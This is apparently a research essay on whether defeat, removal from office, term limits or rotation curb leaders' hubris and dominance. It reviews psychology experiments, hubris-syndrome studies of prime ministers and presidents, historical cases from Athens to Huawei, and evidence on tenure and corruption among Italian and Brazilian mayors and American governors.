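People differ widely in how they react when someone attacks their opinion of themselves. In *Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression*, Bushman and Baumeister (1998) tested whether people with an inflated view of themselves become aggressive when others dispute it. They measured narcissism using a questionnaire with statements such as "If I ruled the world it would be a much better place".

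In their first experiment, 260 students each wrote a paragraph about abortion. Half got high marks and a note calling theirs a great essay. The others got low marks and a note calling theirs one of the worst essays the reader had ever seen. Each student then played a reaction game against the supposed critic and could blast the critic with noise of up to 105 decibels. The insult increased aggression overall, but most among narcissists. The correlation between narcissism and aggression was 0.37 after an insult and 0.18 after praise. Self-esteem, measured separately, did not predict aggression.

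In the second experiment, with 280 students, half played against the critic and half against someone who had not seen the essay. Narcissism was correlated with aggression, at 0.25, only among insulted students who played against the critic. The retaliation therefore seems to have been aimed at the critic and not at whoever was nearby, although the predicted interaction between narcissism, insult and target narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

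Other studies support the main finding. *Looking again and harder for a link between low self-esteem* (2009) describes a new experiment and a field study. Highly narcissistic people were more aggressive than others only after insult or humiliation, and only towards the critic. In *The link between narcissism and aggression*, Kjærvik and Bushman (2021) pooled 437 studies of 123,043 people and found a correlation of 0.29 under provocation and 0.12 without it. They also found that narcissists were more aggressive towards third parties, although the second of the 1998 experiments had not found this. Bushman also worked on the original research, but the review draws on far more than his own experiments. Even the higher correlation leaves most of the variation in aggression unexplained.

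These studies examined reactions to insults rather than lost contests, so they bear only indirectly on imposed defeats. Bushman and Baumeister describe a closer experiment by Frederick Rhodewalt and Carolyn Morf. When participants succeeded at first and then failed, the narcissists among them became exceptionally angry, partly because they had taken personal credit for the success. A leader who loses for the first time after a long run of wins is in much the same position. But Rhodewalt and Morf measured anger, which does not always lead to retaliation.

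### Leaders who feel incompetent or insecure

In all four studies in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, Fast and Chen (2009) found that people with power were more aggressive if they felt incompetent in the area where they held it. Two of the studies measured participants' power at work. In another, participants recalled having power, and in the remaining one the researchers gave it to them in the laboratory.

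In one test, participants with power could choose a partner's tasks. Those who felt incompetent were more likely to sabotage the partner by choosing difficult ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What To Do When the Boss is a Bully?*. Praise for their leadership ability removed the effect. *The Psychologist* describes a similar result among people who held power in real life. After writing about a time they had been incompetent, they described themselves as highly aggressive, unless they had also written about a value important to them. The second result is self-reported, and neither test involved losing a contest.

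Still, an imposed defeat can make leaders feel incompetent while leaving all their power in place, the combination Fast and Chen found most harmful to subordinates. They point out that flattery should calm such a boss, but flattering a leader after a defeat could undo any humility the defeat produced. Treating demoted mice with ketamine posed a similar problem.

The prospect of losing power can also change how leaders behave. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on whether leaders put their group's goals or their own position first. Most leaders served the group, but those who had a strong desire for dominance and whose power was unstable withheld useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member and kept a capable person from influencing the group's work. They stopped when the group was competing against a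 rival.

*On keeping your enemies close* reports that leaders with unstable power chose to be physically closer to a group member who threatened their position, apparently to watch that person. They did not do this when their power was secure, when a rival group was present or when the other person posed no threat.

These leaders had not yet lost anything. If a leader knew that outsiders planned occasional losses, the leader's power might become unstable in this way. A dominant leader might then spend the time between defeats weakening possible successors, and the group would lose both its best members' abilities and any benefit from a humbler leader.

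Status loss can also impair performance. Marr and Thau (2014) compared people of high and low status after a similar loss, both in professional baseball and in laboratory experiments. Those who had started with high status performed worse afterwards. An organisation that imposes a defeat on its leader may therefore get worse leadership for a while, whether or not the leader becomes less domineering.

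Other leaders may hardly react to defeat. Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015) found that when their companies' earnings forecasts proved wrong, overconfident chief executives made less use of this feedback to improve later forecasts than others did. A forecasting error is a much milder setback than losing a contest, but the finding fits the possibility that some people, like the mice with striatal damage, respond less to losses than to wins.

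### When defeat lowers dominance and when it raises it

None of these experiments randomly assigned defeats to people with real power and a long record of winning and then followed their behaviour for months. Any list of the conditions under which defeat humbles or provokes people is therefore provisional.

Defeat seems most likely to lower dominance when it is clear and impersonal, and when it leaves the loser with little power to use against others. Losing power matters most, because it limits the damage even if the loser is furious. Having no rematch may also help, since some losers in Mehta and Josephs's experiment were eager to face the same opponent again. People who were already stressed before a defeat may be more inclined to withdraw, but a brake that worked only on stressed leaders would be of limited use.

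Defeat seems most likely to provoke people who are narcissistic or strongly motivated by dominance, particularly when it humiliates them personally. The danger increases if they keep their power but begin to doubt their competence or fear being replaced. A common enemy made insecure leaders more cooperative in the laboratory, but outside the laboratory the same effect could give a threatened leader a reason to start a conflict. Many of the leaders people most want to restrain are likely to be narcissistic or strongly motivated by dominance, so studies of ordinary students may understate the risk of imposing defeat on them.

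Arranged defeats would also have to stay secret. The rigged contests worked only because participants believed the results were genuine. A leader who discovered that someone had arranged a defeat could deny that it showed any weakness and treat it as an attack. Outsiders would have to deceive the leader repeatedly, and each new defeat would give the leader another chance to find out.

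## Whether hubris fades after loss of office

Unlike an arranged defeat, removing a leader from office doesn't require deceiving them, and it leaves them much less power to take revenge. If removal also made leaders less hubristic, it would be safe to consult them afterwards, give them other posts or even bring them back. If not, the public would be safe only while they stayed out of office. Owen said in 2010 that hubris syndrome "tends to fade as power passes away from the individual".

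Journalists have repeated as fact the claim that hubris syndrome fades after loss of office. The Independent's *Power corrupts but it also plays with your mind* says that the syndrome "tends to remit on leaving office". *Power and Autistic Traits* is more cautious, saying that writers on the syndrome assume it remits.

### The study behind the claim

In a 2009 study in *Brain*, Owen and Davidson used biographical material to compare the behaviour in office of American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years with their 14 criteria. Owen ruled out anyone with an apparent psychiatric illness, including any history of depression, because the manic phases of bipolar disorder are hard to recognise from biographies alone. This rule excludes many leaders. *Psychiatry and politicians* (Gerald Russell, 2011) reports that Owen lists seven presidents who he thinks had a mental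 illness in office between 1906 and 2006.

Owen and Davidson judged that five leaders had hubris syndrome: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?* (Jarrett, 2009) lists Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan and John Major among the leaders Owen and Davidson thought had governed without it.

Five people are a very small sample for judging what usually happens, and Owen's 2010 speech describes the later behaviour of only two of them, Bush and Blair. Of these, only Bush seemed to improve. Chamberlain, another of the five, died six months after he resigned in 1940.

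Owen and Davidson also discussed remission when considering how to classify the syndrome. They wondered whether it was a reaction to circumstances rather than a personality disorder. Such a reaction starts with something like a stressful experience and "ultimately disappears in response to environmental change". They were also struck by the instability of narcissistic personality disorder, since only about half of those diagnosed still qualify at follow-up. Seven of the 14 criteria for hubris syndrome come from that disorder. This makes remission more plausible but harder to attribute to the loss of office, because some hubristic leaders might have improved even if they had stayed.

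Owen and Davidson's support for term limits doesn't depend on hubris syndrome fading after leaders leave office. If the syndrome takes years to develop, a term limit could prevent it in some leaders, even if it never faded in those who did develop it.

### What leaders' speeches show

Speeches are a record that doesn't depend on a biographer's selection. In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2013), Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, including Owen, compared the speeches of Thatcher and Blair with those of Major. They measured entropy, which is higher when a text is less predictable, because they thought a reckless leader might speak less predictably. They also looked for words that became more or less common over each leader's time in office, and for words that were unusually frequent in periods of hubris.

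Entropy fluctuated for all three prime ministers, but for Thatcher and Blair it tended to rise during periods when their behaviour seemed hubristic. Throughout their time in office, both also used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major ever did. This seems to fit the royal "we", one of the 14 criteria for hubris syndrome. But leaders are supposed to acquire the syndrome in office, and Thatcher and Blair may always have talked this way. In Blair's speeches, "I" and "me" also became more common over time, which would lower the ratio.

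On this account, Thatcher's hubris first appeared in the celebrations after the Falklands War of 1982 and then subsided, possibly because of the influence of her deputy, William Whitelaw. It returned after Whitelaw resigned. She was prime minister throughout, so hubris may be able to fade without loss of office. Owen gives a similar account of Franklin Roosevelt, who tried to enlarge the Supreme Court ten months after the death of Louis Howe, the one adviser who would call him a damned fool.

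Garrard and colleagues studied language in office, so their work can't show what happened afterwards. Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, came closer, because one of their subjects lost power and regained it. They analysed 454 short and probably unprepared parliamentary replies and remarks made between 1998 and 2018 by four Hungarian prime ministers, two of whom served more than one term. Hungarian verbs have different endings for "I" and "we", so the researchers could count these as well as pronouns.

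| Prime minister and term | "We" as a share of first-person pronouns (per cent) | "We" as a share of first-person verb endings (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23 | 30 |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54 | 45 |
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42 | 32 |
| Viktor Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57 | 46 |
| Viktor Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54 | 40 |

Orbán used "we" more in his second term than in his first, so the eight years he spent out of office between them evidently did not prevent the rise. But he returned with a two-thirds majority, which gave him far more power than before. The figures are also averages over whole terms, so he could have returned speaking modestly and changed within months. He may also have had little hubris to lose when he left office in 2002. Gyurcsány's share of "we" rose even more steeply without a break, though his first-term figure comes from only 26 pronouns.

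Magyari and colleagues also tentatively analyzed speeches the two men gave as ordinary members of parliament. They report this analysis in a supplement, and in the main article they draw no conclusion from it about whether hubris fades.

Even a clear fall in a leader's use of "we" after leaving office would be hard to interpret. Magyari and colleagues acknowledge that people of high status use the word more anyway. A prime minister speaks for a government, and a former prime minister may switch to "I" only because that role has ended. Selten cites newer work suggesting that machine learning can distinguish hubristic from non-hubristic speech, but a program trained on leaders in office could also mistake the end of that role for a decline in hubris.

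Orbán's second loss of power, after 16 years in office rather than four, now offers a better test. His party lost the 2026 election by a landslide and kept about 55 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to the podcast This Authoritarian Life. If he keeps speaking in public without a script, researchers can compare his language before and after the defeat.

### Four leaders after their fall

Bush fits the claim best. Owen thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 brought on a growing hubris over Iraq, which Vice President Dick Cheney made worse. The failures that followed the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq eventually seemed to lessen it, and it appeared to abate in retirement. On this account, Bush's hubris began to fade while he was still president, so those failures may have contributed as much as leaving office.

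Blair is an exception to the pattern of hubris fading after a leader loses office. His party forced him out in 2007, and Owen thought he remained in denial about his conduct over Iraq and was intent on rebuilding his legacy. Three years later, Blair seemed to Owen "just as carried away by hubris as he had been in office".

Owen deserves credit for reporting a case against his own claim, but he is hardly a neutral judge of Blair. He supported the Iraq war, and later told The Conversation that Blair had lied to him about the intelligence on Iraq's weapons when they spoke at Downing Street before it began. Russell's own assessment examines Lloyd George and Richard Nixon, and leaves out Bush and Blair because the events were too recent.

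Russell finds strong evidence of hubris syndrome in Nixon, especially after his landslide re-election in 1972. Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about the president's mental stability that he told the military chiefs to consult him before carrying out Nixon's orders. Nixon resigned in August 1974 to avoid near-certain impeachment. By early 1975 his health was improving, and he later regained respect as an elder statesman in foreign affairs.

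This looks like remission, but relief could explain it just as well. Nixon's mental state had worsened further in his last 18 months as president, as the threat of impeachment grew, and his successor pardoned him a month after he resigned. He had also suffered from anxiety and depression and misused alcohol, so Owen's rule about earlier illness would probably exclude him. Nor do better health and a better reputation show that he became humbler.

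Napoleon is a much older case, and his invasion of Russia is one of Selten's examples of hubris. He abdicated in April 1814, and the victorious powers gave him the small island of Elba to rule. Losing his empire did not end his ambition. Less than a year later he sailed back to France with about a thousand men, retook power within weeks and raised a new army, which lost at Waterloo in June 1815. The British then sent him to St Helena, in the South Atlantic, where he died in 1821. He never returned from there, but this is not evidence that his character changed, because the distance and the British garrison were enough to keep him on the island.

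### A faded drive or a lost opportunity

A leader needs both the drive and the opportunity to govern recklessly. A former president who still despises advice can no longer start a war, but that protection ends if the person returns to power, as Napoleon did in France in 1815.

The definition of hubris syndrome makes it easy to mistake a leader's lost opportunity to act for a loss of drive. Owen and Davidson call the syndrome "a disorder of the possession of power", and Russell's revised criteria also require the person to be in a position of power. Read strictly, these definitions imply that every leader recovers on the day they leave office. Selten instead proposes to define the syndrome as a personality change that follows great power or overwhelming success, which leaves open how long it lasts. He adds that, judging from anecdotes, the lack of self-criticism often persists. A former leader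 could therefore stop acting recklessly only because they no longer have the power to do so, and remain certain of having been right. Owen's description of Blair is close to this.

The simple learning rule also gives little reason to expect a leader's confidence to fade after leaving office, because confidence changes only after a result. A leader who wins every election and then retires on schedule never has a loss to lower it. If voters or colleagues throw a leader out, that single large loss lowers confidence, which then stays at the new level if no more contests follow. It would fall further only if the leader forgot old victories or met new defeats in private life.

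A better reason to expect a real change is that leaders' surroundings change when they leave office. Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, notes that supreme leaders become isolated from the effects of their decisions and encourage their advisers to be sycophants. Most people who leave office lose many of their flatterers and have to live with more of the consequences of their decisions. If flattery and isolation sustain hubris, it should fade in former leaders who return to ordinary life and persist in those who remain surrounded by admirers. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups.

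Researchers also disagree about how much of hubris comes from the person. In a 2025 essay collection reviewed in *Hubris, ancient and modern* (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 2026), Dennis Tourish argues that scholars have overemphasised the pathologies of business leaders and overlooked how companies promote hubris. If he is right, removal might end the leader's hubris but expose the successor to the same conditions. In another essay, Ana Guinote and Kyoo Hwa Kim trace hubris to power combined with a person's disposition. On their view, a former leader might become less hubristic but would keep the disposition that contributed to it.

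Hubris may also seem to fade because fewer people are watching. Owen's evidence on Thatcher and Blair comes partly from people who worked with them, all of whom, he says, noticed a change in personality after several years in power. Russell thinks only those close to a leader's decisions are likely to notice such a change. When the leader leaves, most of these people go to work for someone else. The press will also rarely report it if a former prime minister ignores advice on, for example, the board of a charity.

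Age and illness also make it harder to tell whether hubris has faded. Thatcher gave up public speaking in 2002 after several small strokes, so nobody could tell from her later silence whether she had become more humble. Illness can also change how leaders speak while they are still in office. The neurologist Peter Garrard found significant changes in Harold Wilson's Commons speeches that might be early signs of dementia, though he wanted further work to confirm the link (University of Southampton, *Changing language in Harold Wilson's Commons speeches indicates cognitive deterioration*, 2008). If such an illness made a hubristic leader quieter, the change could easily be mistaken for a loss of hubris.

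The timing of removal can also make it seem more effective than it is. Parties are most likely to turn on a leader when the leader's behaviour is at its worst. Unusually bad behaviour tends to be less bad later, so some improvement would be likely even if removal had no effect.

### Whether it is a disorder at all

Some critics reject the syndrome as a medical category. MacSuibhne argued in 2009 that leaders who grow out of control are a political problem, and that it is an error to apply the concept of disease to them. The psychiatrist Simon Wessely warned against using pejorative terms for people whose behaviour is difficult, dangerous or different. He also asked whether Owen drew his most telling insights from medicine or from politics.

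Russell answers that Owen's idea doesn't depend on calling hubris an illness. A syndrome is only a set of signs that occur together more often than apart, and psychiatrists already diagnose many conditions much milder than psychosis. He accepts the danger of stigma but points out that any psychiatric diagnosis carries it. Owen has said that the medical profession may come to treat hubris as an occupational hazard of leadership, and that this would not make it any less serious.

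This reply works against MacSuibhne, because a leader's character could change in office and change back afterwards without disease causing either change. It works less well against Freedman, who studies decisions about war and peace. He asks how anyone can judge when self-confidence becomes excessive or boldness becomes recklessness. Thatcher's enormous gamble in the Falklands succeeded, but he suggests that people would still be debating her recklessness if it had failed. Claims of remission face the same difficulty, because former leaders make fewer decisions that can go spectacularly wrong and so give observers fewer reasons to call their behaviour hubristic in hindsight.

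Russell objects that no single one of the 14 criteria is necessary for the diagnosis. He would replace the list with a judgement about whether a person in power is making unwise and risky decisions that harm the people he or she represents. Owen welcomed this as informed criticism, but Russell's test would make remission even harder to study, because people who have left office no longer represent anyone.

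### What a follow-up study would measure

Selten proposes two studies. One would recruit very successful young politicians and business people who agree to be followed over time. In the other, a group of experts would follow heads of government who have been in office for more than eight or ten years. The first would measure people before they gain power, which biographies rarely do. Either could test for remission if the researchers kept following their subjects for several years after they left office.

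To find out whether hubris fades, researchers would need measures that don't depend on holding office. Overconfidence is fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask each person for forecasts with a stated probability and check how many came true. Someone who is 90 per cent sure each time but right only 60 per cent of the time is overconfident. To test openness to correction, researchers could ask people to make an estimate, show them a well-informed adviser's figure and see whether they revise their own. The best witnesses to contempt would be relatives and old friends who had known the leader before, during and after office.

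Researchers would have to give former leaders some power again to tell whether they had lost the drive to dominate or only the opportunity. Each leader could run a team in a realistic crisis exercise, with money at stake and subordinates who disagree. Leaders whose drive had faded would listen about as well as they did before taking office, while those who had lost only the opportunity would soon go back to overruling people.

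The study would also need comparison groups. Leaders who stayed in office would show how much people change without losing power, and candidates who narrowly missed office would show the effects of ageing in similarly ambitious people. Regular medical examinations would help identify dementia and strokes. Researchers should record how each leader left, because a retirement planned years ahead may have a different effect from a sudden expulsion.

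Recruiting participants would be the hardest part. The worst affected may refuse to cooperate, as Selten fears, or drop out as their power grows. There are also too few heads of government for a useful sample, so researchers would have to include chief executives, mayors and heads of universities. These people lose office more often, and their relatives and staff may be more willing to talk.

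## Term limits and rotation in office

Term limits have to work by stopping any one person from holding power long enough to build up too much of it. The case for them can't depend on hubris fading after office, because nobody has shown that it reliably does.

Leaders can learn about their own strength from a defeat, but not from reaching a term limit. Suppose a leader believes the odds are 4 to 1 that she is the strongest candidate, and that she would be twice as likely to lose an election if she were not. A defeat should then cut the odds to 2 to 1. The end of her final term should leave them at 4 to 1, because the law removes strong and weak leaders alike. The simple learning rule supports the same distinction.

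In December 2016, a month before the two-term limit ended his presidency, Barack Obama said that he could have won again. He may have been right, but term limits remove leaders without an election to test whether they could have won.

Term limits restrict the power that leaders accumulate over time, as they appoint people who owe them their jobs and as rivals give up. The limits also restrict the number of elections a leader can win, and so some of the growth in confidence that comes from winning. But leaders also win votes in parliament and quarrels with colleagues, and two terms leave time for hundreds of such victories.

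A term limit may weaken a leader before it takes effect. In *Term Limits*, a guide to the research, Fowler (2024) suggests that other officials may have less reason to please someone who will soon leave office. This is an advantage for anyone worried about dominance, but it makes ordinary governing harder.

### Lots, short terms and ostracism in Athens

The Athenians of the fifth and fourth centuries BC chose most of their officials by lot for a single year. The Council of 500, which prepared the business of the citizens' assembly, took in new members every year, and nobody could serve more than twice in a lifetime. Its chairman held the post for one day and could never hold it again.

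Choosing officeholders by lot interrupts the feedback loop earlier than a term limit does, because nobody has to beat rivals to take office. Someone who wins an election may conclude from the victory that he deserves to rule. A term limit can remove him without a defeat, but only after he has held power.

Athens exempted its generals from term limits. The assembly elected ten each year and could re-elect them as often as it liked. According to Plutarch, Pericles held the post for fifteen years in a row, and he became the most influential man in the city.

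The Athenians could use ostracism against very influential men. Once a year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, citizens met about two months later and each scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery. If at least 6,000 people voted, the man with the most votes had ten days to leave Athens and had to stay away for ten years. He faced no charge or trial, and he kept his property and citizenship.

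Ostracism was closer to a defeat than a term limit is, because the vote singled out one man and he could not know years ahead when it would come. But he did not have to take it as a sign of weakness, since the Athenians used it against men they thought too powerful. The exiles' later careers varied widely. The Athenians exiled Aristides in 482 BC, but he returned two years later when Persia invaded and went on to command their army at Plataea. They exiled Themistocles about a decade after Aristides, and he ended his life as a governor for the Persian king.

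The last known ostracism, in about 416 BC, removed neither of its obvious targets, Nicias and Alcibiades, the leading politicians of the day. Their supporters joined forces and voted out a lesser figure, Hyperbolus. The Athenians never used ostracism again. Any brake that depends on a vote can fail this way, because the people it is meant to restrain often have the best-organised followers.

### The Roman consulship and the American debate

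Two consuls headed the Roman Republic for one-year terms, and each could block the other. By the late Republic, the law required a former consul to wait ten years before holding the office again. The wait gave other men time to build their own followings, though it probably had little effect on the former consul's confidence. It also exposed him to the courts, because Romans could not normally prosecute a sitting consul.

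Rome limited consuls to one year in office, but the limit didn't apply to military commands, so one man could keep an army for years after his consulship. Julius Caesar was consul in 59 BC, left office when his term ended, and spent most of the next decade commanding legions in Gaul. In 49 BC he marched on Italy with soldiers who were by then loyal to him.

Americans argued over term limits when they designed their presidency. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) recounts that Thomas Jefferson favored limits as a curb on ambition, while Alexander Hamilton feared that former presidents would make mischief. The paper describes a term limit as a precommitment: citizens decide in advance not to keep a popular leader, because they may not want that leader to go when the term ends.

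A fixed term also protects its holder. As Ginsburg and his co-authors explain, a president who can't lose office between elections is free to adopt painful policies that bring benefits later. A prime minister lacks this protection because parliament can usually remove the government at any time. A fixed term can therefore make a leader harder to correct until it ends. This is a reason to keep terms short if dominance is the main worry, but short terms also have drawbacks.

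### Rotating chairs in Switzerland and at Huawei

Seven federal councillors govern Switzerland jointly. Each year parliament elects one of them as president for a one-year term, by custom in order of seniority, and nobody can hold the post two years running. The president chairs the council's meetings, represents the country and continues to run a ministry, but cannot give orders to the other six.

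Councillors can stay for a long time, because parliament nearly always re-elects those who want to continue. Karl Schenk sat on the council for 31 years from 1864 and was president six times. The Swiss therefore keep experienced people in government while rotating the most visible post, the presidency, among them. Rotation is hard to credit for the absence of a Swiss strongman, though, because the presidency has so little power that even a permanent president would struggle to dominate the other councillors.

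Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, also rotated its top jobs. In the early 2010s three of its deputy chairmen began taking six-month turns as chief executive, and in 2018 the company changed this to a rotating chair of the board. But the founder, Ren Zhengfei, kept a veto over major decisions throughout. The rotation may have done more to stop any deputy from becoming a rival to Ren than to restrain Ren himself.

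### What longer tenure did in Italian towns

Andrew Jackson, the American president from 1829 to 1837, was among the first to argue that rotation would cure corruption in long-serving officials. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, tested the idea on Italian mayors. They and the other economists and political scientists who have studied tenure measured its effects on corruption, spending and competition for contracts, but not on the officeholder's drive to dominate. Those outcomes don't show how domineering a mayor is, since one who bullies people can still run honest auctions and one who doesn't can still waste public money.

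Coviello and Gagliarducci used records of 28,058 public works auctions that Italian towns held between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid by offering a percentage off the town's maximum price, so a smaller winning discount means the town paid more.

Simply comparing new mayors with long-serving ones would be misleading, because voters may keep the mayors who run good auctions, or corrupt mayors may use favours to stay in office. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore compared towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the sitting mayor narrowly lost to a newcomer. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups of towns should be alike on average in everything except the mayor's time in office.

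An extra term reduced the number of bidders by about 11 per cent and the winning discount by about 6 per cent. It made a firm from the town's own region 5 per cent more likely to win and raised the largest share of contracts going to a single firm by 26 per cent. The extra cost was small, roughly €3,400 on an average project of €540,000. Plots of the results show a visible jump between narrow losers and narrow winners in the number of bidders and in repeat awards to one firm, but not in the discount or in the success of local firms.

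Another weakness of the comparison is that only 22 of the 1,553 second-term mayors were allowed to stand again. Mayors who know they are leaving might run worse auctions for that reason alone.

A law of March 1993 provided a better way to separate the two. It limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun before it passed. A mayor first elected shortly before the law could therefore serve three terms, while one first elected shortly afterwards could serve only two. Coviello and Gagliarducci compared mayors who were in their third term by 2000 with those in their second, most of whom had also reached their limit. In this comparison, an extra term reduced the number of bidders by 17 per cent and the discount by 10 per cent, and raised the largest share going to one firm by 37 per cent. The effect on local firms was no longer statistically significant.

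They think the most likely explanation is that mayors and contractors need time to learn whom they can trust in a corrupt deal. They have no direct evidence of wrongdoing, but they did test whether experienced mayors pay more to get better work. Where they had data on delivery, each extra term added about a month of delay, which counts against this. One possible channel for corruption is the mayor's power to appoint the official who runs each auction. The share of auctions run by the most-used official averaged 60 per cent, and it rose by about a fifth with each extra term.

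This is good evidence that time in office can harm public business in a way that a term limit would stop. But the harm seems to come from relationships, which even a humble mayor could form.

### What politicians do in their last term

A term limit also creates a last term, in which the officeholder is no longer seeking re-election. Ferraz and Finan studied this in Brazil, where mayors can serve two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began auditing towns chosen by public lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about a week in each town checking how federal money had been used. In one town, officials posted calls for bids to supply school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

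*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) compared audit reports from 270 towns with first-term mayors and 206 with second-term mayors. Corruption affected 5.5 per cent of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. Adjusting for differences between the towns and the mayors widened the gap to 2.7 percentage points, or about US$55,000 for the average town.

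The lottery prevented auditors from picking towns they already suspected, but it did not determine which towns had second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won re-election with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. The estimates ranged from 2.8 to 4.7 points, depending on the statistical method, though the estimate from the method with the fewest assumptions was too imprecise to be conclusive.

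In Brazil, every second-term mayor had spent longer in office and could not serve another consecutive term. The close races can't separate these two effects, and the Italian results suggest that some of the extra corruption came from longer tenure. Ferraz and Finan tried to rule out tenure as the explanation by looking at first-term mayors who had already served as a mayor or local councillor. These mayors were still less corrupt than second-term mayors. But councillors don't control a town's contracts, so serving on a council may do little to prepare someone for corrupt dealing as mayor.

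Comparing towns by their level of local scrutiny provides stronger evidence that elections matter. Where a town had local media or a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors differed little in corruption. In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points. Ferraz and Finan argue that if second-term mayors were more corrupt only because they had learned to steal, the gap would appear in every town. But corrupt relationships may grow fastest where no journalist is watching, so time in office could also explain part of the pattern.

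Italian mayors in their last term did not behave like Brazilian ones. After accounting for time in office, Coviello and Gagliarducci found that auctions drew about 10 per cent more bidders when the mayor could not stand again, with no difference in price. Many of these mayors still had political careers to protect. About 46 per cent later won another post in the same town government, whereas only 12 per cent of the Brazilian second-term mayors won their office back in the 2008 election. In small Italian towns, where mayors had less chance of moving up, those at their term limit ran worse auctions. Officeholders' behaviour in their last term therefore seems to depend on their career prospects.

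### American governors and the length of the limit

Research on last terms began with American governors, whom Besley and Case (1995) studied from 1950 to 1986 in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*. Their method, which *Lecture 12 Politicians II* sets out as an equation, compares policy in the same state when its governor could and could not run again. It removes lasting differences between states and changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Taxes and spending changed when a limit applied, but only under Democratic governors, and Besley and Case also found lower state income in those years.

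Fowler points out that higher spending isn't obviously worse. The comparison also mixes incentives with ability, because governors at their limit have less reason to work hard for voters, but many have already won re-election and so may be more capable than average. When Besley and Case extended their data into the 1990s, they found that the spending effect had gradually disappeared.

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) explain why in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. In the 1950s, most governors under a term limit could serve only one term. Many states later allowed a second, so governors in their last term were increasingly people whom voters had already seen in office and re-elected.

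They support this with a model. For example, suppose half of new governors are competent. Competent governors always succeed if they work hard and succeed 60 per cent of the time if they don't, while incompetent ones never succeed. Voters re-elect only those who succeed. Under a one-term limit, nobody has a reason to work hard, so 30 per cent of governors succeed. If a second term is possible and worth the effort, competent governors work hard in their first term, so 50 per cent of first-term governors succeed. They stop working hard in their second and last term, but voters have already removed the incompetent, so 60 per cent succeed.

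The difference between 30 and 50 per cent comes from accountability, because these governors are equally able and differ only in their incentives. The difference between 30 and 60 per cent comes from competence, because none of these governors can run again. Alt and his colleagues made the same comparisons with real governors in 14 states that moved from one-term to two-term limits between 1950 and 2000.

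| Compared with first-term governors who could not run again | Spending per person | Taxes per person | Cost of borrowing | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-term governors who could run again (accountability) | 5 per cent lower | 4 per cent lower | 0.06 points lower | 0.66 points higher |
| Second-term governors who could not run again (competence) | 4 per cent lower | 3 per cent lower | 0.07 points lower | 0.45 points higher |

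All of these differences were statistically significant except the growth figure for competence. The researchers also ran the analysis without whoever was in office when the limits changed, because states might have relaxed their limits to keep an unusually good governor, which would exaggerate the results. Most of the estimates then grew larger. Their measure of competence combines the weeding out of bad governors with what the good ones learn on the job, and they could not separate the two.

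The effects of a term limit depend heavily on how many terms it allows. A one-term limit gives a governor the least time to become entrenched, but it reduces accountability and competence. A two-term limit lets voters judge each governor once, so accountability is lost mainly in the second term.

Smart and Sturm argue on theoretical grounds in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit can be better than none. A limit makes office less valuable, they reason, so incumbents have less reason to hide their own preferences to win re-election, and voters can see more clearly whom to remove after the first term. If they are right, a limit could make a leader with domineering aims easier to recognise, though this helps only if voters can still remove that leader.

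### Short terms and rotating staff

How long politicians may serve in total is a separate choice from how often they must face the voters. In *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025) studied 21 American states that lengthened governors' terms from two years to four. They compared the change in each state's finances with that in states that had not lengthened terms at the time. Longer terms reduced both spending and revenue by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the size of the state's economy. The reduction was mostly in day-to-day spending and was concentrated where governors could run again and expected a close race.

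The researchers think a longer term makes the office more valuable, so governors try harder to keep it. They also found that candidates for four-year terms were more likely to have a college degree. Longer terms also had drawbacks, including a larger gap between spending in election years and in other years. Dal Bó and Rossi, as described by Coviello and Gagliarducci, found that members of Argentina's lower house who were randomly assigned four-year terms got more legislative work done than those assigned two-year terms.

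These findings count against copying Athens or Rome too closely. One four-year term may work better than two two-year terms, but the findings don't show that eight years are better than four. Rotation with a ban on standing again would also avoid constant campaigning, but it would remove the re-election incentive that seems to explain the American result.

Rotation can also move officials between posts while keeping them employed. The German federal government does this as a precaution against corruption. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Abbink (2004) tested the idea with volunteers who played either potential bribers or public officials. Some volunteers kept the same partner throughout, while others were randomly re-paired each round. Re-pairing significantly reduced both the size of bribes and the number of wasteful decisions officials made in return.

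Courts won't enforce a bribe, so someone who pays one has to trust the official to return the favour. An official who expects more bribes from the same person has a reason to return it, and rotation removes that reason. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports a later pair of experiments in which officials were more likely to keep the bribe without returning the favour when they faced strangers. Germans in the role of firms seem to have anticipated this, since they offered fewer and smaller bribes under rotation.

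The experiments exaggerate how thoroughly rotation breaks up relationships, because the players changed partners every round. A real official who moves every few years has time to form new relationships, and colleagues can pass on word of who is willing to deal. Still, staff rotation might have prevented some of the harm in Italy, where long-serving mayors relied more and more on the same auction managers. It would not have required removing any mayors, but it would have left their power over everyone else unchanged.

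### Entrenchment against experience

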